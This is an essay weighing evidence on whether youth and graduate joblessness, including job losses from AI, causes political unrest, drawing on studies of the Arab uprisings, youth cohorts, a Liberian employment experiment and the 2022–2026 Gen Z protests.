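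Joblessness, protest and the fall of a government can each happen without the others. In Madagascar in 2025, according to GlobalMarkets' *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs*, people protested over power cuts and water shortages, but the president lost office because an elite military unit led a coup. Protests of the same size might have achieved nothing in a country with a loyal army.

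### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation of unrest among the jobless is that they have little to lose. At the invented wages used earlier, 100 a month for informal work and 250 for a call-centre job, ten days of protesting would cost a kiosk keeper about 33 and a call-centre agent about 83. If the call centre stops hiring and a graduate has to keep a kiosk instead, those ten days cost her 50 less. She can still write a leaflet or argue with an official as well as before.

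A second explanation is disappointment. An essay from the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East, argues that people rise up when their lives fall short of what they expected, not because of hardship alone. By this account, a graduate who sells phone credit is angry because her parents paid for her degree, while a neighbour who left school at twelve may be poorer but never expected an office job.

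The third concerns the youth bulge, political scientists' term for a population in which people aged 15 to 24 make up a large share of adults. Jobs and school places run short in such populations, and armed groups can recruit cheaply.

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, offers a fourth explanation, which he calls elite overproduction. A society produces more people who expect wealth and power than it has positions for. Some of those who miss out turn against the system and lead other discontented people, whose living standards have been falling.

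| Explanation | People most likely to cause trouble | Conditions that should bring it on |
|---|---|---|
| Little to lose | Anyone whose work pays badly | A weak job market |
| Disappointed expectations | People who earn less than their schooling led them to expect | Schooling that grows faster than good jobs |
| Youth bulge | The young in general | A high share of young people among adults |
| Elite overproduction | Ambitious graduates and the followers they recruit | More contenders than positions, usually over decades |

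AI cannot change the size of a generation already born, so it has no bearing on the youth-bulge explanation of unrest. It can add to what Turchin calls elite overproduction, in which too many people compete for too few elite positions, but growth in the number of graduates can add more. If 1,000 graduates compete for 500 good posts, 500 miss out. If AI removes a fifth of the posts, 600 miss out. If the number of graduates instead rises by half while the posts stay the same, 1,000 miss out, and college enrolment worldwide has tripled since 1990. Turchin's theory also concerns people who want to run a ministry or a large firm, and few applicants for customer-service jobs are competing for those positions.

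### Schooling and jobs before the Arab uprisings

*Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) provides the best-known evidence for a link between schooling, poor job prospects and revolt. Eight of the twenty countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010 belong to the Arab League. The average rose from 2.6 to 7.1 years in Egypt and from 3.2 to 7.3 in Tunisia. Egypt, Tunisia, Yemen and Iran combined large gains in schooling with high unemployment, and all four had mass protests. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates also expanded schooling, but they had low unemployment and stayed fairly calm.

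That pattern rests on a handful of countries, so *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (Campante and Chor, 2011) also examines individuals, using nearly 200,000 responses to the World Values Survey from 84 countries. Campante and Chor predicted each person's income from schooling, age, occupation and other characteristics, then compared it with the income the person reported. More educated people everywhere are more likely to protest. Among people who earned less than predicted, schooling was more strongly linked to joining demonstrations, going on strike or occupying buildings, but not to signing petitions or discussing politics, which take little time.

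Campante and Chor think this pattern favours the first explanation, because lost earnings matter only for activities that use up working hours. But disappointment could produce the same result, since an angry person may well think a petition too weak. The income figures are also people's own estimates of which tenth of the income distribution they belong to. The link between protesting and earning less than one's education predicts is a correlation, and a rebellious temperament may contribute to both.

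They then tested whether the same mixture removes governments. For each country and five-year period from 1990 to 2009 they recorded whether the chief executive changed, and estimated an equation of this form:

probability of a new leader = Φ(a × unemployment + b × schooling gain + c × unemployment × schooling gain + country effect + period effect)

Φ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, such as religion or geography. The estimate of c was positive, meaning that unemployment was more strongly associated with a change of leader where schooling had recently grown. A rise in unemployment of about six percentage points was associated with a roughly 36% higher chance of a new leader. About seven-tenths of that increase came from unemployment alone and three-tenths from its combination with schooling.

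If outsourcing provided 100,000 fewer first jobs, Philippine unemployment could rise by 0.19 points. On Campante and Chor's estimate, that would raise the chance of a new leader by only about 1%, and only if unemployment causes the change. They say more work is needed to establish that it does. A corrupt or incompetent government could cause both the unemployment and its own removal.

The equation also counts peaceful changes of leader. A government losing an election because of unemployment is not instability, and elections may be the main reason countries with similar joblessness fare so differently. Campante and Chor found 19 countries outside the Middle East with high unemployment and large gains in schooling, and 13 of them changed their leader between 2005 and 2009. Of the eight such countries in the Middle East, only Iran and Iraq did, and Iraq was emerging from foreign occupation.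 The 19 countries outside the Middle East averaged 8.3 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10, while the eight in the Middle East averaged 1.1.

Kazakhstan was the only undemocratic country in the first group, and they said they would not be shocked to see instability there before long. Deadly unrest broke out in January 2022, after fuel prices rose. But a forecast with no date was always fairly likely to come true, and no one in 2012 could have used it to predict when trouble would come.

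Campante and Chor also give evidence against attributing the Arab uprisings to the very young. The share of people aged 15 to 24 had fallen in Tunisia, Jordan, Algeria and Morocco by 2010, while the share aged 25 to 39 had grown in every Arab country with a major uprising. If that pattern holds, a fall in the hiring of new graduates might affect politics several years later, when the people who missed out on first jobs reach their thirties.

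### Youth unemployment, youth cohorts and war

Research on organised violence gives less support to the idea that joblessness causes unrest. In *Youth Unemployment and Political Instability in Selected Developing Countries* (2013), a study of 24 countries, Azeng and Yogo found that youth unemployment was associated with a significantly higher risk of instability. When they repeated the analysis with 40 countries in *Youth Unemployment, Education and Political Instability* (2015), they concluded that the relationship was "not robust", and that unemployment may be a symptom of the slow growth, inflation and inequality that also produce conflict.

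Their measures and results give more reason for caution. They used young people's share of all the unemployed rather than the youth unemployment rate, so a country with 4% unemployment and one with 20% get the same score if half the jobless in each are young. Their main outcome is a scale of political violence that runs from 0 to 10 and averages 0.7 in their data. A ten-point rise in the youth share is associated with a rise of 0.25 to 1.7 on that scale, depending on what else they control for. More schooling weakens the link in two versions of the model and strengthens it in a third, so these results do not show whether jobless graduates pose a greater risk of political violence than other jobless people.

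Azeng and Yogo suggest that youth unemployment may lead to demonstrations even where it doesn't lead to coups, but they had no data on demonstrations. Their sample does not include India, Kenya or Nepal, and it has only one year of data for several African countries.

*Youth unemployment and political instability in Côte d'Ivoire* reports a positive correlation between the two. The country had two civil wars between 2002 and 2011, and wars close businesses, so the fighting caused at least some of the unemployment.

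The size of youth cohorts is easier to link to conflict than unemployment is, because fighting can affect unemployment but not how many children were born twenty years earlier. Urdal (2006), in *A Clash of Generations?*, compared countries on armed conflict from 1950 to 2000 and on terrorism and rioting from 1984 to 1995, and found that large youth cohorts were associated with a higher risk of all three. In a later survey of this research, also titled *A Clash of Generations?*, Urdal (2012) reports that the risk of armed conflict rises by more than 4% for each percentage point increase in young people's share of the adult population.

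Compounded over the twenty-point gap between many poor countries and a typical rich one, this makes the risk about two and a half times as high. But new wars are rare. If the yearly risk were 2% in the older country (an invented figure), it would be 5% in the younger one, which would still have no outbreak in 19 years out of 20. Two other well-known studies found no effect. Urdal argues that this is partly because they measured young people as a share of the whole population, including children.

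His research gives little support to the idea that graduates drive unrest. In a study of 120 countries, he and Bilal Barakat found that large cohorts of young men raised the risk of conflict most where few of them had been to secondary school. They found no sign that rapid growth in secondary or university education raised the risk. According to a Wilson Center presentation of the 2006 results, fast university growth in a country with many young people raised the risk of terrorism, but not of riots or war. Terrorism needs only a few committed people, so a surplus of frustrated graduates could plausibly add to it without moving the wider public. This is the closest statistical test of Turchin's idea, but it is a loose one. University growth produces a surplus of graduates only if posts don't grow with it, and Turchin's contenders usually compete for office before anyone turns to violence.

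Results within countries are mixed too. Across 27 Indian states from 1956 to 2002, Urdal found more political violence where the population was younger, and more rioting where a young population coincided with high urban inequality. Urdal and Kristian Hoelscher then counted disturbances ranging from strikes to armed attacks in 55 large cities in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and found that cities with many young men generally had no more of them than other cities. The city study is more relevant here because outsourcing offices and jobless graduates are both concentrated in large cities, but it lacked a good measure of unemployment for each city.

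### What a job changes, in Liberia

All the evidence so far is correlational. A field experiment can show the effect of work itself, because the work is assigned at random. Blattman and Annan (2014), in *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?*, studied 1,123 Liberian men, most of them former fighters and many of them living off illegal mining, logging or rubber tapping. A charity offered 640 of the men, chosen at random, three or four months of farm training and counselling, followed by tools and supplies worth about $125. The whole programme cost about $1,275 a person.

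J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia* reports that, fourteen months later, the men who had been offered places spent about three fewer hours a week (18%) on illegal extraction and roughly three more on farming. War had meanwhile broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, where recruiters were looking for Liberian mercenaries. The men offered places did about a fifth less of the things that lead to signing up, such as talking to a recruiter, and were 40% less likely to say that they would fight for $1,000. Nobody in the study went to fight, because the war ended quickly.

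Because of a mishap, about a third of the trainees never got some of their supplies, and the charity promised them cash later instead. These men cut their illegal work by 32%, compared with 15% for those who had received everything, probably because they risked losing the payment if they left the village. Blattman and Annan (2016) conclude that men respond to small changes in what peaceful work pays, especially when they expect more money later.

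The first explanation therefore holds for this kind of violence, because illegal mining and fighting for pay are jobs, and a better job competes with them. The men's attitudes to violence and democracy did not change, and neither did their participation in community life. Blattman and Annan cite a cash programme in Uganda that raised incomes substantially but had little effect on political behaviour, and a programme for former fighters in Burundi with similar results. Work may make men less likely to be recruited without making them more satisfied with their government.

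The men reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the charity wanted to hear. They were 30 years old on average, with six years of schooling. A job may not have the same effect on whether a graduate in Manila or Cairo joins a demonstration, since nobody pays her to go and an evening march need not clash with her shift.

### The protests of 2022 to 2026

Young people have led a series of protests in the past few years. *ILO links youth joblessness in Nepal to growing political frustration* (Karki, 2026) reports that the ILO's *Global Employment Trends for Youth*, published in August 2026, attributes Kenya's protests of 2024 and 2025 to joblessness, corruption and a belief that political institutions were failing the young. The ILO report draws a parallel with Nepal, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, where it says frustration over poor job prospects can lead to unrest.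 Third World Network, an advocacy organisation, quotes commentators who also blame neoliberal economic policies, a claim the ILO does not make.

The protesters' own demands only partly fit this. The table draws on GlobalMarkets and Dhar's *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (2026), a sympathetic left-wing essay, and adds widely reported facts for Sri Lanka, Kenya and Morocco.

| Country and year | What set the protests off | What followed |
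|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2022 | Shortages of fuel and food as the state went bankrupt | The president fled |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Quotas for government jobs | About 1,400 deaths; the prime minister fled |
| Kenya, 2024 | A bill to raise taxes | The president withdrew the bill |
| Indonesia, 2025 | New perks for politicians during a cost-of-living squeeze | Deadly riots; the government stayed |
| Nepal, 2025 | A ban on social media platforms | At least 77 deaths; the prime minister resigned |
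| Madagascar, 2025 | Power cuts and water shortages | A military coup |
| Morocco, 2025 | Poor hospitals and schools while the state built football stadiums | The government promised more money for both |

Of these protests, only Bangladesh's began with a demand about jobs. Students there objected to rules that reserved many government posts for particular groups, which makes it the clearest recent case of graduates fighting over a fixed number of good positions. The other protests began over something a government had done or failed to do.

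Protesters' slogans may not fully reflect their motives, however. Crowds in Cairo in 2011 demanded the fall of the regime, but when the International Republican Institute polled Egyptians that April, 64% of those who said they had taken part gave low living standards or lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave lack of democracy. People's Review's *A year of Gen Z protest* (2026), published on the anniversary of Nepal's uprising, describes the social media ban as an immediate trigger and attributes the deeper anger to unemployment, corruption, nepotism and political privilege. The ILO may therefore be right that joblessness helped bring people onto the streets, but nobody has yet shown how much it mattered compared with corruption.

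If joblessness were the main cause of the protests, it should have risen before them. Global youth unemployment was at a two-decade low in 2023, the year before young Kenyans stormed their parliament, and it has barely changed since. UN News writes of "skyrocketing youth unemployment" in Nepal, but the ILO gives no figure for the country in its discussion of unrest. GZERO Media's *The kids are not alright* puts Nepal's rate above 20% but gives no trend. A high rate can explain why people are angry year after year, but not why Nepalis rose up in one particular week of September.

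The link between joblessness and unrest fits Morocco better than the Philippines, because North Africa is among the regions where youth unemployment has risen most since 2023. Large crowds marched in Manila in September 2025 over the theft of flood-control money. National unemployment that month was 3.8%, well below this autumn's rate.

Regional comparisons also give little support to the ILO's case. Youth unemployment is 8.4% in sub-Saharan Africa, far below the world average, yet Kenya and Madagascar had two of the most dramatic uprisings. The rate in the Arab States is about three times as high as in sub-Saharan Africa. A Kenyan graduate who runs a market stall counts as employed but may be as frustrated as an unemployed Jordanian, so the unemployment rate is a poor predictor of where protests will occur.

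Egypt and Jordan have had high graduate unemployment for years, but neither appears in the lists of recent youth protests in DW's *Why the youth jobs crisis is becoming global* (2026) or Misra's *From France to Nepal* (2026). One reason is fear of the police. Another may be the memory of what followed 2011, when hope gave way to despair after counter-revolution and civil war, according to the Economic Research Forum's essay. People weigh what a protest is likely to achieve as well as what they risk by joining it. This would also explain why successful protests spread, since young Nepalis had watched Sri Lankans and Bangladeshis force out their rulers.

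In *Gen Z‑led uprisings across Asia*, Niraula and Sharma (2026) credit only Nepal's uprising with a transfer of governing power, though Bangladesh's arguably led to one too.

This year's protests fit the explanation even less well. DW reports that worry about youth unemployment contributed to protests in South Africa and Morocco. Misra writes that some of the worst riots in France's modern history began with pupils angry about the state of their schools, which has nothing to do with how poor countries develop.

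### Is there evidence that AI causes unrest?

The unrest in Nepal is the most cited case, but it can't show an effect of AI. The country has little outsourcing for AI to displace, and its young people were short of good jobs long before ChatGPT. The unrest in Madagascar can't show one either, because the grievance there was a lack of electricity.

India would be a better test, because its software firms have cut their hiring of graduates and it now has a youth movement of its own. The Cockroach Janta Party began as a satirical project on social media and quickly gained national attention. According to DW, concern about youth unemployment helped give rise to it. That concern predates AI's effect on hiring, and a popular satirical project does not amount to an uprising. Still, if AI has begun to affect politics in any developing country, India is a likely one.

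The studies of unrest described above do not measure exposure to AI, and their data predate generative AI. Commentators who link AI to unrest tend to combine two separate claims. GZERO Media, for example, calls AI the top reason why young people fail to find work and warns that protests could multiply. Its evidence is that British advertisements for software and IT jobs fell by half between 2020 and 2025, and that 39% of 850 business leaders in seven large economies said they had replaced entry-level roles with AI. It cites no study of AI and unrest, and none of those seven economies is among the countries whose protests it describes.

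Sara Elder, the ILO's expert on youth employment, told DW that AI may be one reason it is weak but that others matter more, chiefly that economies create too few jobs for the number of young people. Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, told GlobalMarkets in 2025 that she did not expect AI to raise unemployment much. Companies have since adopted AI faster than many people expected, so her forecast may prove wrong.

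To test properly whether generative AI has increased unrest, researchers would need to count protests by city and month and check whether they rose more after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in cities where more young people held jobs exposed to AI. Those cities are usually capitals, where people protest anyway because the government is there. Researchers would therefore have to compare each city with its own past, allow for elections and price rises, and check whether the protesters were the people who had lost out on office jobs. A survey taken in the crowd, like the Egyptian poll of 2011, would help with the last check.

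A survey by the consultancy EY found this spring that German students were much less optimistic about finding suitable work than two years earlier. Even a survey that asked directly about AI would measure only people's expectations. A student who thinks software will take her job may choose another degree, move abroad or put up with it rather than protest.

If disappointed expectations cause unrest, fear of AI could still cause it before any jobs disappear. Students could become angry at the government because they believe AI has ruined their prospects, even if hiring has not fallen. A count of lost jobs would not include this political effect.

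### Few jobs, slow losses and the state's choices

Sceptics have a strong case that AI would add relatively little to joblessness in developing countries. The ILO estimates that 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 are in the occupations most exposed to AI. If a tenth of those jobs vanished, 5.6 million young people would have to find other work or go without, most of them in high-income countries. The number in developing countries would be small compared with the tens of millions already out of work.

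The losses would also come slowly. A firm can hire fewer beginners without laying anyone off, and the people it would have hired never meet each other. A tax bill or a social media ban, by contrast, affects millions of people on the same day and comes from a government that can repeal it. Protesters have no obvious target when an American headphone company starts using software to answer its phones. Mass layoffs at one large employer, or a law that visibly favoured the software firms, would be more likely to provoke protest.

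Governments can also respond with repression, but its record is poor. Bangladesh's government killed about 1,400 people and still fell, and Nepal's ban on social media set off the revolt that brought down its government. Urdal notes that several studies find the least conflict in harsh autocracies and full democracies, and the most in countries between the two, where people have room to organise but little chance of removing their rulers peacefully.

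Governments can respond to graduate unemployment by hiring. Arab rulers raised public pay in 2011, as Campante and Chor mention, and Egypt promised its graduates state jobs for decades. This gets expensive as the number of graduates grows, and the jobs themselves can become a source of conflict, as they did in Bangladesh.

Governments can also let people leave. Urdal calls emigration an escape valve for countries with many young people, and cites a survey in which almost half of young Arabs wanted to leave because of jobs or education. He warns that pressure may build if rich countries restrict immigration. But Nepal's government fell even though the country was already a major source of migrant workers, with remittances worth about a quarter of its national income. Emigration may remove people who would have protested, or it may leave their siblings resenting a country that offers them no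 prospects except leaving.

Graduates in a capital city have more political influence than their numbers alone would give them, because they live near parliament and the television stations. This is the best reply to the sceptics. Campante and Chor's survey evidence shows that educated people protest more, and that those with poor pay protest most. In a city of 20 million, half of one per cent of residents is a crowd of 100,000, enough to fill a large square and be seen around the world. A few hundred thousand people waiting for office jobs could supply that crowd several times over, even if they have no visible effect on the national unemployment rate.

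But filling a square with protesters has seldom been enough to bring down a government. In the Egyptian poll, 28% of adults said they had joined the protests, several times the share who were unemployed, whatever their schooling. Some of them had no doubt only watched the protests on television. Even so, 41% of respondents said they struggled to feed their families, and their anger was not about office work. Dhar describes students and workers converging on the prime minister's residence in Dhaka. Jobless graduates may be good at starting and organising protests, but to bring down a government they need people with other grievances to join them, and AI is not the cause of most of those grievances.

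Geography affects how much unrest among jobless graduates threatens a national government. Outsourcing offices cluster around Manila, and most of Egypt's white-collar vacancies are in Cairo and Giza, so disappointed applicants there are in or near the capital. India's software industry is mostly in Bangalore, Hyderabad, Pune and Chennai, all far from Delhi, though there is a smaller cluster in Delhi's suburbs. Graduates turned away in Pune are more likely to cause trouble for the state government than for the national one.
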